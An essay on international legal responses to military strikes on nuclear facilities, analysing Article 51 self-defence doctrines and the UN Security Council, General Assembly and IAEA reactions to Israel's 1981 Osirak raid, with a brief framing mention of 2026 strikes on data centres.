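# International legal reactions to military strikes on nuclear facilities, from Osirak to Iran, and what they imply for attacks on AI facilities

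## The rules by which a strike on a nuclear site is judged

Since 1981 several states have bombed nuclear facilities in other countries, usually saying that they aimed to stop an adversary from building a nuclear weapon. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a suspected reactor at al-Kibar in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, and strikes on Iran resumed in 2026. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak raid, hardly any government commented on al-Kibar, and states divided openly over Iran. Most of the legal dispute is about self-defence, in particular whether a state may use force against a weapon that does not exist yet. The dispute now matters beyond the nuclear field, because combatants in the 2026 Gulf war also struck data centres, which house the computers used to train and run AI models.

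### The ban on force and the exception to it

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, forbids member states to threaten or use force against one another. The Charter allows two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force to maintain or restore peace, but it authorised none of the strikes just listed. Their legality therefore depends on the other exception, Article 51, which preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs".

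An armed attack means military force against a state's territory or against its troops and embassies abroad. Even a ruinous trade embargo does not count. "Collective" means that one state may defend another, provided the other has a right to defend itself. The right of self-defence lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and a state that invokes it must report to the Council immediately. These reports, known as Article 51 letters, are the best record of what a government claims the law is. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, has treated a missing letter as a sign that the state itself may not have believed it was acting in self-defence.

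States are bound by unwritten customary law as well as by the Charter. A customary rule exists when states generally behave in a certain way because they accept that the law permits or requires it, an acceptance lawyers call *opinio juris*. Habit alone is not enough. Governments everywhere roll out a red carpet for visiting presidents, for example, but none of them does so because it thinks the law requires it. Once formed, a customary rule binds all states, except perhaps one that objected throughout its formation, and it can change if enough states come to act and speak differently. Custom matters here because the Charter calls self-defence an "inherent" right. Lawyers who favour a wide right argue that this word preserved the older customary right in full, despite the Charter's reference to an armed attack.

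### Three readings of self-defence

Taken literally, "if an armed attack occurs" means that a state must wait until the attack has begun. *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (Wilmshurst, 2005) is a statement of the rules prepared at the London think tank Chatham House after consultation with British lawyers and scholars. It points out that many who hold this strict reading accept that an attack has already begun once preparations are active and far advanced, if the attacker has both the intent and the means.

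A second reading also allows anticipatory self-defence, meaning force against an imminent armed attack. The classic statement of this doctrine is a century older than the Charter. In December 1837 a force from British Canada crossed into the United States, set fire to the steamboat *Caroline*, which had been supplying Canadian rebels, and sent it over Niagara Falls. Britain pleaded self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". In 1842 both governments accepted this formula.

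The incident fits the doctrine of anticipatory self-defence rather awkwardly. Wilmshurst cites it as a case in which an attack had already taken place and the defender acted to prevent the next one. Even lawyers who reject the doctrine may accept the use of force in such a case. A state that has already exchanged fire with the country whose reactor it wants to bomb can use this point to present the raid as further defence in a fight the other side began.

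Most lawyers accept some version of the second reading. In 2004 the United Nations High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, which Secretary-General Kofi Annan had appointed to review collective security, said that under long-established international law a threatened state may use force if the attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate. The ICJ has not settled the matter. In its 1986 judgment on American support for armed rebels in Nicaragua, it expressly left open whether a state may respond to an attack that is imminent but has not begun.

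The widest reading would allow preventive force, meaning force against a danger that is not yet imminent. The panel's example was a state acquiring, with allegedly hostile intent, the capability to make nuclear weapons. The case for striking early, as the panel put it, is that some harms are so great that no state can risk waiting for them to become imminent, and that an early strike may do less damage than a late one, since destroying a working reactor can spread radioactive fallout.

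The panel nonetheless rejected unilateral preventive force, on the grounds that "allowing one to so act is to allow all." It said that a state with good arguments and good evidence should take them to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive action. If the Council refuses, the panel reasoned, there is by definition still time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*, Washington had wanted the panel to bring "preemptive action" explicitly within the Charter's language on self-defence, but the panel recommended only that the Council itself consider acting earlier.

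Wilmshurst also finds no legal basis for preventive force, and objects that its justification cannot be tested later. If a state strikes ahead of an impending attack, later events may show that no attack was coming, and a paper from the Stanley Center suggests that the state could then face some kind of judgment, if only a political one. A preventive strike is not open to that check, because nobody can establish afterwards whether the threat would have materialised.

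Suppose a government learns that a hostile neighbour's leader has ordered an attack for the morning, and sees the neighbour fuelling its missiles. On the strictest reading, the government must wait for the launch, although many who hold that view would treat the fuelling under orders as the start of the attack. On the second reading, it may bomb the missiles tonight if nothing else will stop them. Now suppose the neighbour is building a reactor that could yield plutonium for a bomb in five years. Only the third reading permits a raid on the reactor, because nobody has ordered an attack and the neighbour may never decide to build the bomb, let alone use it.

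Defenders of such raids usually try to narrow that gap by reinterpreting imminence. The older view requires that the attack be about to happen, while the newer one lets a state act when it has reached its last chance to defend itself effectively. Wilmshurst partly accepts the newer view, and would weigh the gravity of the threatened attack, the attacker's capability and past record, and the likelihood of any warning. But even on the newer view, the last chance must be a chance to stop an attack. Another state's possession of weapons of mass destruction, without a hostile intent to use them, does not by itself give anyone a right to strike, and it matters whether that state has the weapon or only parts for one.

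Karnavas, an international criminal lawyer, takes the idea a good deal further in *The Israeli Strike on Iran*, his defence of the June 2025 attack. He concedes that a capability "months or a year away" is not imminent by classical standards. But he argues that nobody can undo a nuclear capability once a state has it, so the test should be whether this is the last chance to prevent the capability by force, rather than the last chance to stop an attack. Every successful weapons programme passes through such a last chance, whether or not its owner means to attack anybody. On this reasoning India could lawfully have bombed Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, and Pakistan could have made the same argument about India's reactors. Karnavas has a serious point about the danger of waiting too long, but his test would leave the imminence requirement with very little effect.

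### Necessity, proportionality and the conduct of the strike

A state that satisfies one of these readings must still pass two further tests, which come from customary law rather than the text of Article 51. The first, necessity, requires that no practical alternative to force is likely to end or avert the attack. Ongoing talks or working inspections count heavily against the attacker. An analysis of the June 2025 strikes published by IFSH, a peace-research institute in Hamburg, raised this objection because Israel attacked while the United States and Iran were negotiating. It is less clear how much benefit of the doubt a government deserves. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, which concerned American attacks on Iranian oil installations, the ICJ called the test "strict and objective" and left the attacking state no discretion. Wilmshurst adds that in practice a government can only assess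 in good faith the facts it has at the time.

Proportionality limits the response to the force needed to stop the attack. This limit is easier to apply when the attack is under way or plainly coming. A state may sink a fleet that is about to sail against it, for example, but not flatten the enemy's capital. With preventive force there is no such attack, so the lawyers for the state using it have to measure its response against a hypothetical one. Karnavas expects Israel to compare its strikes with the nuclear annihilation of a small country, which would make almost any bombing campaign look modest.

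All of this belongs to use-of-force law, the rules on when a state may resort to force. Humanitarian law separately governs how armed forces may fight once a conflict exists, and it binds both aggressor and victim. It confines attacks to military objectives, meaning roughly objects whose destruction brings a definite military advantage, and requires care for civilians. A strike can satisfy one body of law and breach the other. For example, a country defending itself against invasion would breach humanitarian law if it bombed a power reactor with no thought for the towns downwind. An aggressor that hits an isolated weapons laboratory at night may follow every rule of targeting and still have started an illegal war. The special protection for nuclear sites is narrow. As IFSH explains, Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, covers only nuclear power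 plants, which leaves out enrichment plants and research reactors. Israel never joined the Protocol, and the United States signed it without ratifying.

### The non-proliferation bargain

Attackers often point to their target's record under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and open their nuclear material to inspection. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. But much of the technology can serve both civilian and military purposes. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it for a bomb if they run for longer, so a state can come quite close to a weapon before it has clearly broken its promise.

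The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is older than the treaty, carries out the inspections. Under its safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count it, seal it, film it and take samples to verify that none has gone to weapons. Article XII of the IAEA Statute sets out what happens if the inspectors' findings do not match the declaration or they cannot get in. Inspectors report noncompliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, the agency's 35-member executive organ. The Board decides by simple majority, and no member has a veto. If it finds noncompliance, it must call on the state to remedy the breach and must report it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

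A noncompliance finding is a decision that a state has breached its safeguards agreement. It may rest on undeclared material or refused access, and does not necessarily mean that the state is building a bomb. If the state fails to correct the breach in reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of supplied material and equipment, and the agency can suspend the state's membership rights. Any harsher measure, including force, is a matter for the Security Council. Neither the NPT nor the Statute authorises a member state to use force on its own, whether to punish a breach or to end one.

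### Who can judge a strike

Only the Security Council can both condemn a strike and compel a response. Under the United Nations Charter, it can determine that a state has breached the peace or committed aggression, and it can impose sanctions or authorise force. Member states must carry out its decisions. A substantive resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members, which are also the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on coercive measures under Chapter VII. The United States can therefore veto sanctions over its own air raid, or over an ally's. Because a single permanent member can defeat a resolution, the speeches and the vote count are often better evidence of what states think than the fact that it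 failed.

Every member state has a vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly can recommend measures by a two-thirds majority but cannot order them. The Charter bars it from making recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it, though in practice the Assembly interprets this limit loosely. Within the IAEA, the Board and the General Conference, the assembly of all its members, can criticise an attack on a safeguarded site. The IAEA Statute also allows the Conference, by a two-thirds majority and on the Board's recommendation, to suspend a member that persistently violates the Statute. In principle, this could apply to a state that bombs reactors as well as to one that hides them. Neither the Board nor the Conference can issue a binding ruling on whether an attack was lawful self-defence.

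The ICJ can issue a binding ruling only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and few governments that bomb reactors will accept it voluntarily. The IAEA Statute refers disputes about its interpretation to the Court, but to use that route a bombed state would have to frame its complaint as one about the IAEA's rules, not the bombing. Even a state that won would have to ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, and that request would again be subject to veto.

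Because the Council is so often blocked and it is so hard to bring a case before the Court, individual governments do much of the judging. A foreign minister's statement doesn't bind other states, but it is evidence of what states accept as law. In some circumstances, a minister's silence is too. The most informative statements give a legal reason. A government takes a position on Article 51 when it calls a raid a breach of the Charter, but not when it only calls the raid "regrettable".

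## The 1981 Osirak raid: condemnation and later reassessment

On Sunday 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s and six F-15s attacked the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre near Baghdad. In two minutes they destroyed a $275 million research reactor that France was helping Iraq to build. Iraq called it Tamuz-1, but it is better known as Osirak, after the French design, Osiris. Four people died, including a French technician, although Israel had at first reported that no foreign experts were hurt. Ruys (2018), in *Israel’s Airstrike Against Iraq’s Osiraq Nuclear Reactor*, describes the raid as the first open attack by one country on another's nuclear facilities. Earlier attacks had been covert or disputed. An explosion in France had wrecked the reactor's core in April 1979, and aircraft with Iranian markings had bombed Tuwaitha in September 1980. Some people suspected Israel of both.

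The reactor contained no fuel when Israel bombed it. About 12 kilograms of French uranium, enriched to 93 per cent and therefore usable in a weapon, had reached Tuwaitha a year earlier. IAEA inspectors had checked it on arrival and again in January 1981, and found nothing missing. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since it came into force in 1970 and accepted safeguards on all its declared nuclear work. Israel had never joined, and many governments believed it had already built nuclear weapons.

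### Israel's case for striking early

Israel wrote to the Security Council the day after the raid. Yehuda Blum, the Israeli ambassador and a professor of international law, presented Israel's full argument at the Council's 2280th meeting on 12 June (UN Security Council, 1981).

Blum started with the hostility between the two countries. Iraq had joined the Arab wars against Israel in 1948, 1967 and 1973. Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria had signed armistice agreements in 1949, but Iraq had refused and still considered itself at war. Blum complained that Iraq wanted the privileges of a belligerent and the legal protections of peace at the same time. He pleaded self-defence and used the state of war to show what Iraq would do with a bomb, but he did not claim that the Charter's ban on force had lapsed between the two states.

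His evidence that Iraq wanted a bomb was circumstantial but not frivolous. In 1974 Iraq had tried to buy a 500-megawatt reactor of a type developed to produce plutonium for weapons. It got Osirak instead, and insisted on weapons-grade fuel when France offered a less enriched substitute called Caramel. The French reactor on which Osirak was modeled had been running on Caramel since 1979. Italy had also sold Iraq a "hot cell," a shielded laboratory where technicians can separate plutonium from irradiated uranium. Iraq was stockpiling natural uranium even though it had plenty of oil and had not yet built any power station that could use the uranium.

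From this Blum concluded that Iraq could have had a weapons capability by the mid-1980s. The reactor's fuel would have been enough for three or four bombs, or the reactor could have made enough plutonium for one bomb a year. Some of his supporting quotations were unreliable. For example, Israel's letter had relied on a statement by Saddam Hussein that the reactor was aimed at Israel, but it later emerged that Israel had taken his words out of context.

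Israel struck in June 1981, about four years before the earliest date it expected Iraq to have a bomb. Blum explained the timing by saying that Osirak was about to go "hot", meaning that a nuclear reaction would soon be running in its core. He said in one passage that this was less than a month away, and in another that it would happen by early September at the latest. Bombing the reactor after that, he argued, would have spread fallout over Baghdad and harmed tens of thousands of people. Israel had spared two smaller reactors in Iraq because they were already running. According to Ruys, the French lawyer Georges Fischer found that experts disagreed about how serious the fallout would have been.

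The humanitarian point deserves some weight, since a state determined to destroy a reactor should do so before it contains radioactive material. But Israel had to meet that deadline only to bomb the reactor without releasing such material, not to stop an attack on itself, because Iraq had no nuclear bomb and would still have had to build one and decide to use it. Karnavas's defence of the 2025 strikes on Iran relies on the same kind of deadline.

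Blum knew that his claim went beyond what the *Caroline* formula allowed. At the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), on 19 June, he called it absurd to apply that nineteenth-century test to a state facing nuclear destruction. He argued that the scope of self-defence, a right as old as history, had grown with the power of weapons. He quoted Humphrey Waldock, then President of the ICJ, who had written that the Charter could not oblige a state to let its assailant land the first and perhaps fatal blow.

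This is a good argument against the strictest reading of Article 51. It is a much weaker justification for a raid on an unfinished reactor, because Waldock was writing about a state about to attack. Of the scholars Blum quoted, only Morton Kaplan and Nicholas Katzenbach mentioned an adversary's military build-up, and they too were discussing how to prevent a surprise attack.

### The dispute over the reactor

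Many delegations disputed Israel's factual claims as well as its legal ones. At the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981), on 15 June, the French ambassador said that Tamuz-1 and the smaller Tamuz-2 were exact copies of two civilian research reactors at Saclay in France. He said that inspectors would notice if fuel disappeared. To make plutonium for weapons, he argued, Iraq would have to alter the installation radically and handle several tons of dangerously irradiated material, and someone would discover the operation before it succeeded. He added that Osirak would be an absurd choice for a country that wanted a bomb, because such a country would buy centrifuges to enrich uranium or build a reactor that ran on natural uranium.

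Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's Director General, gave a more careful account on 19 June. He said Iraq could misuse a reactor of this kind in two ways. It could remove the fuel and extract the highly enriched uranium, which inspectors guarded against by counting the fuel elements and checking for dummies. Or it could surround the core with a blanket of natural or depleted uranium, which would slowly turn into plutonium. That blanket would be large enough for an inspector to see.

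Eklund did not deny that the second method could work, and estimated that it could yield up to about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year. The IAEA calls that amount a significant quantity and treats it as roughly enough for one bomb. Blum cited a French official who thought 5 kilograms more likely. The two sides were therefore fairly close on how much plutonium the method could produce, but they disagreed about whether anybody would notice in time.

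On safeguards, Israel had a stronger case than the tone of the debate suggests. Blum, relying largely on a memorandum by three French scientists, pointed out that inspectors would visit Osirak only three or four times a year, with advance notice, and that Iraq could reject individual inspectors. In November 1980, during its war with Iran, Iraq had told the agency that inspectors could not come for the time being. Most importantly, inspectors could examine only what a state had declared, so they would miss a plutonium separation plant built in secret. Eklund had told the Council that safeguards covered about 98 per cent of the nuclear facilities known to the agency outside the nuclear-weapon states, but this figure necessarily excluded any facilities the agency did not know about.

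### Two legal grounds for condemning the raid

The Council debated the raid at nine meetings between 12 and 19 June, and more than thirty states that were not members of the Council took seats. Ruys finds that every state that spoke, except Israel, condemned the attack. Their reasons differed, and those reasons matter more for later cases than the number of condemnations.

Some states held that self-defence requires an armed attack that has actually occurred. Spain told the Council that Article 51 limits self-defence to such cases, and that a right of preventive action would let a state act as "judge, party and policeman" towards another. Mexico also found it inadmissible to plead self-defence where no armed attack had taken place. China spoke of "gangster logic" in June, and told the General Assembly in November that the Charter's wording on this point was precise and clear. For these governments,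 neither better evidence of Iraq's intentions nor a shorter timetable would have made the raid self-defence.

Other states left room for anticipatory self-defence but said Israel had not met its conditions. Sierra Leone said a plea of self-defence fails where no armed attack has taken place "or is imminent". Niger, then a member of the UN Security Council, called the raid aggression and told the Council that neither Israel's security nor its fear of an Iraqi bomb could justify it. It added that no one had proved that Israel faced an imminent attack.

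The most important statement of this kind came from Britain. Sir Anthony Parsons, its ambassador, said that Israel had not been responding to an armed attack by Iraq, that there had been no "instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defense", and that Israel could not justify the raid as a forcible measure of self-protection. In the quoted phrase, Parsons borrowed Daniel Webster's language from the *Caroline* correspondence, which suggests Britain thought that such a necessity could sometimes justify force before an attack.

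Parsons also responded to the suggestion that governments were privately relieved by the raid. He said his own was not, because it did not believe that Iraq could make fissile material for nuclear weapons. Britain therefore disputed Israel's factual claims as well as its legal argument. Its legal objection did not depend on the factual dispute, since an Iraqi bomb programme would still not have been an imminent attack. Margaret Thatcher, the Prime Minister, had told the House of Commons that she would have condemned a similar attack on Israel just as totally.

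Some speakers cannot be counted in just one of the two camps. Olara Otunnu of Uganda, for example, recited the *Caroline* test, which requires a necessity leaving "no moment for deliberation", and pointed out that Israel had spent months planning and rehearsing the raid. A few sentences later he said that Article 51 permits self-defence only in response to an armed attack. He could argue that the raid failed the *Caroline* test without accepting that test himself. Ruys cites Uganda and Oman under both headings. He concludes that the debates revealed a crack in the *opinio juris* of states over imminent attacks and a categorical rejection of preventive self-defence.

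The objections to preventive force were mostly about who would decide when to use it. Ireland told the UN Security Council it was deeply worried that Israel claimed a right to carry out such strikes again. Otunnu asked what would stop a future leader under electoral pressure from bombing a neighbour's nuclear site to impress voters, a pointed question because Israel was due to hold an election on 30 June. Spain said other countries could follow Israel's example and try to destroy the nuclear capacity Israel was said to have.

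Delegations raised the same concern again in the General Assembly that November. The European Community rejected any reading of Article 51 broad enough to let a state strike what it *alleged* to be a hostile state's weapons programme. Sweden warned that such a reading would extend self-defence to any conceivable future danger, as judged by the state that felt endangered.

Other states objected mainly that Israel had not tried alternatives first. Japan said that if Israel doubted the IAEA's assurances, it should have sought a peaceful settlement, for instance by taking the matter to the agency. Blum replied that Israel had tried diplomacy for years, urging the European suppliers to stop helping Iraq and asking other friendly governments to use their influence, without result. He also said that Israel had raised the danger in the General Assembly and its committees, but he did not claim that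 it had brought a complaint about Osirak to the Security Council before bombing it.

### Why the American vote proves less than the others

The United States condemned the raid on this narrower ground. Jeane Kirkpatrick, its ambassador, told the Council on 19 June that the attack had shocked her government, but that the Council had to consider its context. She quoted President Reagan as saying that Israel had reason for concern given Iraq's history and "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move". She criticised Israel for not exhausting the diplomatic means available to it and for damaging the confidence on which the peace process relied. Ruys describes her statements to the Council as a rather mild rebuke that essentially condemned the failure to exhaust peaceful means.

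In use-of-force law, the American objection, as Kirkpatrick put it, concerns necessity rather than whether an attack was imminent. If Israel had taken its evidence to the IAEA and then to the Security Council, and neither had acted, that objection would no longer have applied. Britain would still have had a reason to call the raid unlawful, because Iraq was not about to attack anyone.

The unanimous vote therefore shows that all fifteen Council members were prepared to call this raid unlawful, but not that they all thought every preventive strike was unlawful. Evidence for that broader view has to come from the individual statements of governments other than the United States. This is quite a serious gap for later cases, because the United States had the narrowest objection and also had a veto and the closest ties to Israel.

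We should not exaggerate the gap either. The United States voted for a text that called the raid a clear violation of the Charter, and Kirkpatrick did not endorse Israel's wide reading of Article 51. A state could believe both that Israel should have tried diplomacy first and that it could lawfully strike only if it faced an imminent attack. Courts, similarly, often reject a claim on one ground without ruling on the others.

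Washington's position also limited what the Council could do. Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoon Hammadi, had asked for mandatory sanctions, an end to all military supplies and cooperation that might encourage Israeli aggression, and inspection of Israel's nuclear installations. Kirkpatrick said her government would approve nothing that harmed Israel's basic interests or was "unfairly punitive". She then praised Hammadi for his restraint in the negotiations. Iraq accepted a strong condemnation with no penalty. If it had insisted on sanctions, the United States would probably have vetoed the whole text.

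### What Resolution 487 contains and what it leaves out

All fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 487* on 19 June 1981, according to the Council's voting record, *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)*. Its preamble sets out the facts the Council relied on: Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards, the IAEA had testified that these were working satisfactorily, and Israel had not joined the treaty. The preamble then quotes Article 2(4), the UN Charter's ban on force.

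In paragraph 1 the Council strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations and the norms of ...". It did not mention self-defence, but it must have rejected Israel's plea, because Article 51 provides that nothing in the Charter impairs the right of self-defence, so an act of lawful self-defence cannot violate the Charter. The Council did not say whether the plea failed because there was no armed attack, because no attack was imminent or because Israel had not exhausted diplomacy. This allowed Spain, Britain and the United States to vote for the same sentence.

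In paragraph 2, the Council called on Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats in future. This was a response to a specific threat, as Hammadi had told the Council that Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin had promised to destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it. By calling for an end to threats as well as attacks, the Council refused to accept the raid as the start of a general policy.

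In paragraph 3 the Council described the attack as a serious threat to the entire safeguards regime. Eklund had given the reason that morning when he said that a state outside the NPT had decided it could not rely on the agency's findings and had bombed a site the agency was inspecting. If a country can open its reactor to inspectors and still lose it to an air raid, it has less reason to let them in. Undermining safeguards is a separate wrong from breaching Iraqi sovereignty, and it depends on the reactor having been declared and inspected, so the argument would be much weaker for a hidden reactor.

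Paragraph 4 recognises the "inalienable sovereign right" of Iraq and all other states, especially developing ones, to pursue nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. It requires their programmes to be consistent with the aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but the Council did not itself investigate whether Iraq's programme met this condition. Many speakers from poorer countries had seen the raid as an attempt to keep nuclear technology from them, and Otunnu feared that the third world would remain permanently underdeveloped in science and technology.

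In paragraph 5 the Council called on Israel to urgently place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. The NPT didn't oblige Israel to do so, because Israel wasn't a party. The Council was responding to delegates who had complained throughout the debate that an uninspected and probably nuclear-armed state had bombed an inspected one in the name of non-proliferation. Kirkpatrick could vote for this without much difficulty, since the United States already held that all countries should join the treaty.

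In paragraph 6, the Council considered Iraq "entitled to appropriate redress" and noted that Israel had acknowledged responsibility for the destruction. It set no sum or deadline and appointed nobody to assess the damage, and Iraq never received any compensation. By contrast, ten years later, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, the Council set up a commission to decide the victims' claims and a fund to pay them out of Iraqi oil revenue. Paragraph 7 only asks the Secretary-General to keep the Council informed.

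The Council called the raid premeditated and dangerous to international peace but made no finding of aggression, which is the resolution's most conspicuous omission. Dozens of states had called the raid aggression, and the General Assembly's 1974 definition of the term expressly covers bombardment of another state's territory. Aggression is one of the findings that allow the Council to impose sanctions under Chapter VII, and it imposed none.

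The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, went further. On 13 November 1981 it adopted resolution 36/27 by 109 votes to 2 (Israel and the United States), with 34 abstentions. According to Ruys, the resolution repeated the Council's findings, condemned Israeli "aggression", called on all states to stop arming Israel and asked the Council to take enforcement action. The abstentions are weak evidence of states' views on self-defence, because a government could accept all of Resolution 487 and still not want to endorse an arms embargo. The IAEA's Board and General Conference also condemned the raid, and the agency's members then argued about what further measures to take against Israel.

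### What the inspectors found in 1991

The factual basis of the condemnation looked weaker ten years later. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which coalition aircraft bombed Tuwaitha again, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme in undeclared buildings. Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods, one of which used huge electromagnets, as the United States had done for its first bombs. Meanwhile, IAEA inspectors had kept visiting the declared sites and reporting that all was in order.

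For many people this discovery settled the argument in Israel's favour, and Ruys notes that some scholars saw it as a vindication. Some American officials agreed, although their government had condemned the raid. In 1991 Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, gave a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor to David Ivry, who had commanded the Israeli air force in 1981. Cheney had written on it his thanks for a job that had made the American campaign against Iraq easier. The reasoning is that if Osirak had been making plutonium since 1981, Saddam Hussein might have had a nuclear weapon when he invaded Kuwait in 1990, and other countries might not have dared to drive him out.

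The discovery confirmed what Blum had said about safeguards. Iraq had built facilities in secret, and the inspectors had missed them because they checked only what Iraq had declared. The discovery is much weaker evidence about Osirak itself. The programme the inspectors uncovered relied mainly on enriching uranium, one of the methods the French ambassador had said a country would choose if it wanted a bomb, and most of the programme dated from after the raid.

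In his 2005 article *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, the American political scientist Dan Reiter argued that the raid did not substantially delay Iraq's nuclear programme and may have hastened it. In his view, Iraq would have struggled to use the reactor to build a bomb while French technicians and IAEA inspectors were watching it, and its destruction made Saddam Hussein more committed to getting a bomb by other means.

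Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that after the raid the programme grew from 400 scientists and technicians to 7,000, and from an investment of $400 million to $10 billion. His figures call for some caution because other Iraqi scientists disputed his account of his own role and he had become a public advocate of overthrowing Saddam.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on Iraqi sources, including scientists who had worked in the nuclear programme. She found that before the June 1981 raid Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear weapons option, without a firm decision or an organised effort to build a bomb. After the raid, the regime started a covert weapons programme. It released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist, from detention and put him to work on secret uranium enrichment. Ten years later,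 despite the programme's waste and mismanagement, Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons.

She concluded that the raid backfired by giving Iraq a stronger motive to pursue nuclear weapons, but also that it pushed Iraq from plutonium to a harder and slower technical route. Which effect was larger depends on what Iraq would have done with a working Osirak reactor, and nobody can find that out.

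It is well established that Iraq built most of its weapons programme after the raid, but harder to prove that the raid was the cause. Iraq was fighting a very destructive war with Iran from September 1980 to August 1988, which gave Saddam Hussein a reason to want a bomb even without an Israeli attack. Iraq's purchases in the 1970s are also hard to explain unless someone in Baghdad was already interested in weapons. Still, the raid's supporters have the harder case to make. They cite the programme discovered in 1991 as proof of the danger that Israel removed in 1981, but most of that programme didn't exist in 1981 and, on Braut-Hegghammer's evidence, Iraq built it because of the raid.

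### Whether later knowledge can change the verdict

Even if the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, that alone would not make it lawful. The best-known legal defences of the raid do not rely on the discoveries of 1991. Anthony D'Amato, an American international lawyer, published one in 1983 and returned to the subject in 1996. He acknowledged that scholars were "nearly unanimous" in thinking the raid unlawful, and he did not accept Israel's plea of anticipatory self-defence. He relied instead on Article 2(4), which forbids force "against the territorial integrity or political independence" of a state. D'Amato argued that Israel had not used this kind of force, because it had taken no Iraqi territory and had left the Iraqi government in place.

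Ruys rejects D'Amato's ingenious argument, and he is surely right to. The drafting history of Article 2(4) shows that it was meant as a complete ban. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ ruled against Britain for sweeping mines in Albanian waters without Albania's consent, although Britain was not trying to take Albanian territory. The Security Council also quoted Article 2(4) in Resolution 487 immediately before it found a clear violation of the Charter. D'Amato's reading would also permit far too much. If a raid is lawful because it is brief and takes no land, a state could bomb a harmless reactor, or even a car plant, as freely as a weapons factory.

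Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, argued instead that Israel and Iraq were still technically at war, so the raid was part of an existing conflict. But the UN Charter does not recognise a "state of war" as an exception to its ban on force, and the two countries were not actually fighting in June 1981. No state accepted the argument at the UN, and it would also have allowed Iraq to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona.

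The remaining argument is self-defence. Wilmshurst points out that a government can judge only the facts available to it when it acts. A state that destroys missiles because it reasonably believes they are about to be launched should therefore not become an aggressor if the launch order later turns out to have been a drill. Equally, a state that strikes on thin evidence does not gain a good defence when its suspicion later proves correct. The self-defence claim for Osirak therefore depends on what Israel knew in June 1981 and whether it was reasonable to act on it. Documents and buildings that Iraq produced later in the decade cannot be used to settle that question, though they may make Israel's reading of Iraqi ambitions look more perceptive than most delegations allowed.

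Even if hindsight counted, accepting Israel's factual claims would not necessarily make the raid lawful. According to Ruys, Matt Nydell, writing in the *Virginia Journal of International Law* soon after the raid, accepted that Israel credibly believed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons, that Iraq had the material and skill to build them, and that Israel could not reasonably expect to stop it peacefully. Nydell still found the raid unlawful because Israel had acted to keep Iraq from acquiring power in the future, and no attack was imminent. Ruys reaches the same conclusion and adds that general international law does not forbid states to possess nuclear weapons as such. Iraq had promised not to acquire them when it joined the NPT, but breaking that promise would not in itself be an attack on another state.

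The 1991 discoveries therefore weaken some grounds for condemning the raid more than others. They don't affect Spain's view that self-defence requires an armed attack, or Britain's that it requires an instant and overwhelming necessity. They weaken the claim that Iraq's safeguards record was reason enough for confidence. They pose the greatest difficulty for the American and Japanese position that Israel should have pursued peaceful means first. If the IAEA could overlook a large weapons programme in the 1980s, Israel had some reason to doubt that a complaint to the agency in 1981 would have helped. But Israel could still have gone to the Security Council or put more pressure on France, which had delivered only the first shipment of fuel.

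Reiter's and Braut-Hegghammer's findings have a similarly limited effect. Evidence that the raid enlarged Iraq's programme does not by itself make the raid illegal, because a strike's success or failure does not determine whether it was lawful. The evidence does have some general bearing on necessity, because a government that claims only force will remove a danger ought to have some reason to think force will remove it.

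Iraq also shows how badly hindsight can mislead. After the discoveries of 1991, many officials concluded that suspicion of Saddam Hussein was justified even when inspectors found nothing. In 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq, mainly because it suspected him of developing weapons of mass destruction. In September 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which had searched for these weapons on behalf of the occupying powers, reported finding no evidence that he had stocks of them in 2003.

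## The IAEA's response to Osirak and the search for a ban on attacks

The IAEA's Board of Governors condemned the Osirak raid on 12 June 1981, a week before the Security Council did. In its resolution, reproduced in the IAEA's *Military Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Research Centre* (1981), the Board strongly condemned Israel for a "premeditated and unjustified attack" and urged members to send Iraq emergency help. It also recommended that the General Conference stop technical assistance to Israel and consider suspending Israel's rights of membership.

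### Condemnation without suspension

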